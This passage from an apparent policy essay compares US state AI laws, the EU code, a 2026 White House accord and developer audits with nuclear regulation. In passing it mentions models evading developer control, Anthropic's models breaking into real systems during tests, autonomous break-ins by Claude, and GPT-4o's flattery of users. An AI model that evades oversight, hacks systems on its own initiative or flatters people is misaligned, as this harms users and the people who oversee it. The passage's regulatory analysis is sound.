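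The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

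This definition probably excludes a break-in that a criminal directs Claude through step by step, because the criminal is supplying human oversight. It covers a break-in that Claude carries out on its own initiative if the damage is large enough. California's legislature and Anthropic's risk reports have made nearly the same distinction, although either kind of attack could do the same harm to a bank.

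Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in a compliance document separate from its scaling policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that this document contains no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The law requires a developer to describe how it manages risks from internal use but lets it decide how firmly to commit itself.

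SB 53 protects some employees who report hazards that a developer's safety framework misses. A developer may not punish staff who work on serious safety incidents for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Retaliation cases have the same burden of proof as those under the nuclear whistleblower law.

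This provision doesn't list METR as a recipient, so it may not protect a researcher who talks to that outside evaluator without authorisation. It also does little about a hazard like GPT-4o's flattery, which might harm many people slightly without ever causing the kind of incident the provision requires.

Developers also must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million.

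New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before the law was final, and the final version omits the ban. Without it, none of the three state laws includes a power like a nuclear regulator's power to withhold a licence.

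Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It too applies from January 2027. From 2028, large developers will also need an independent audit every year, which neither of the other two states requires.

Congress could override much of this. Anthropic gave legislators a draft federal bill that, by Mowshowitz's account, was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have displaced a good deal of state law. Calvin thought the draft would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei had argued in June for giving the government that power. After Calvin's criticism, he conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

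For now, members of Congress mostly have to ask developers for information. In August, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information about incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger. The answer would show whether someone had flagged the hazard or nobody had thought of it. A congressional committee could subpoena the records, but an individual member can't.

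### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord that creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models don't hack into systems. It also promised an internal team to check these controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive their reports and see that problems get fixed.

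The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable:

| Date | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
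| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and keep its promise without an audit taking place in 2027. The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

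Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe how they should test. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. They could produce useful standards quickly, since they know the most about their own controls, but they also share an interest in standards that all six can already meet.

The accord may still add something on cyber misuse. Anthropic has now promised the president that it will monitor its models' cyber capabilities, so an auditor could reasonably ask to see how it does so.

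### What an auditor may question

Most of these audits start from the developer's own rules. Under the accord, as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are meant to do, within the broad areas the accord names. Anthropic also commissions a separate outside review about once a year, which its policy limits to whether the company followed its procedures. The Illinois audits also check compliance, and will probably measure developers largely against the frameworks they wrote.

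An auditor with such a brief could confirm that every filter against biological weapons works without asking why the company doesn't assess some other danger.

But a compliance audit can find things that a review of the argument would miss. Anthropic's February risk report showed that the company relied on its filters against biological weapons, but an auditor who tested those filters could have discovered that they weren't working on the contractor platforms.

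Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports can question a report's scope. Under the company's policy, they are asked whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, whether they disagree with its main claims, and what would reduce the danger further. Since July, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers. A reviewer who gets only the chapter on biological weapons is less likely to object that the report leaves out cyber misuse than one who gets the whole report.

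In Europe, signatories must normally also have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or can't find anyone qualified. These evaluators test for the risks that the developer has identified. The AI Office can question the developer's choice of risks and legally require an answer.

### Compared with a nuclear regulator

The AI Office's powers to demand documents, require safeguards and withdraw a model come closest to the NRC's. But a reactor can't start until the NRC finishes reviewing its application, while a developer can release a model in Europe without the AI Office's approval and keep it on sale even if the office never reads the developer's report. OpenAI's committee can block a release, as the NRC can block a reactor from starting, but its members belong to the organisation they oversee. The American states can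 punish a developer for failing to publish a framework or report an incident, but their new laws give them no general power to order an assessment of a risk the developer left out.

### The case against copying it

One reason not to give an AI regulator the NRC's powers is that the science of AI risk is unsettled. Engineers can calculate whether a wall will hold back a given depth of water, but nobody has a comparable method for working out whether a model could help a small team start a pandemic, and experts who examine the same evidence disagree.

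Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is even to write a usable rule. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers could have taken this to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, so the company clarified in April that it meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Fitting two such years into one would require an 81-fold gain, which doubling the researchers' output wouldn't necessarily achieve.

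Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. The company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Congress had copied February's wording into a statute, developers and regulators might still be arguing in court about what it meant.

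Another objection is that regulatory reviews are too slow for AI. The NRC asked American plants for new earthquake studies in 2012, and its staff finished reviewing Diablo Canyon's in 2019. At that pace, a review of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 and which struggled to write a coherent page, would only now be finishing. Long reviews could also put a careful developer behind careless ones in countries that don't require such reviews. Anthropic makes the same argument against stopping development alone.

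This is a good argument against seven-year studies, but a weaker one against any wait. Anthropic has just postponed a model by six weeks for security reasons, and OpenAI gave up an October launch. If the companies can tolerate such delays when their own managers want them, they can probably tolerate a few weeks when a regulator has a specific question.

Fixed lists of risks are the most serious problem, and the history of industrial safety supports the critics. OSHA still hasn't extended its 1992 list of reactive chemicals, and a list of AI risks written into law could become outdated far more quickly. It could also limit what companies assess, because a company that has covered everything on the list can say it has done its duty. Mowshowitz has the same worry about Anthropic's voluntary list, so leaving the choice to developers doesn't solve the problem. A company can change its list faster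 than a legislature can, whether to add risks or remove them.

The European code handles new risks reasonably well by setting a minimum list that companies must assess and requiring them to look for others. California has made its law, SB 53, harder to update. From 2027, a state department will recommend changes each year to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but the department isn't required to do the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

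These objections have little force against the NRC's mildest power, the demand for information. A regulator can ask a question before the science is settled and get an answer within weeks, even about a hazard that nobody had heard of when the law was written. California could let its attorney general or emergency office send a developer a credible warning and require the developer to assess the hazard or explain in writing why not within 30 days. If Anthropic replied that hacking with Claude isn't catastrophic enough to assess, it would have to say how much damage it expected and what evidence would change its mind.
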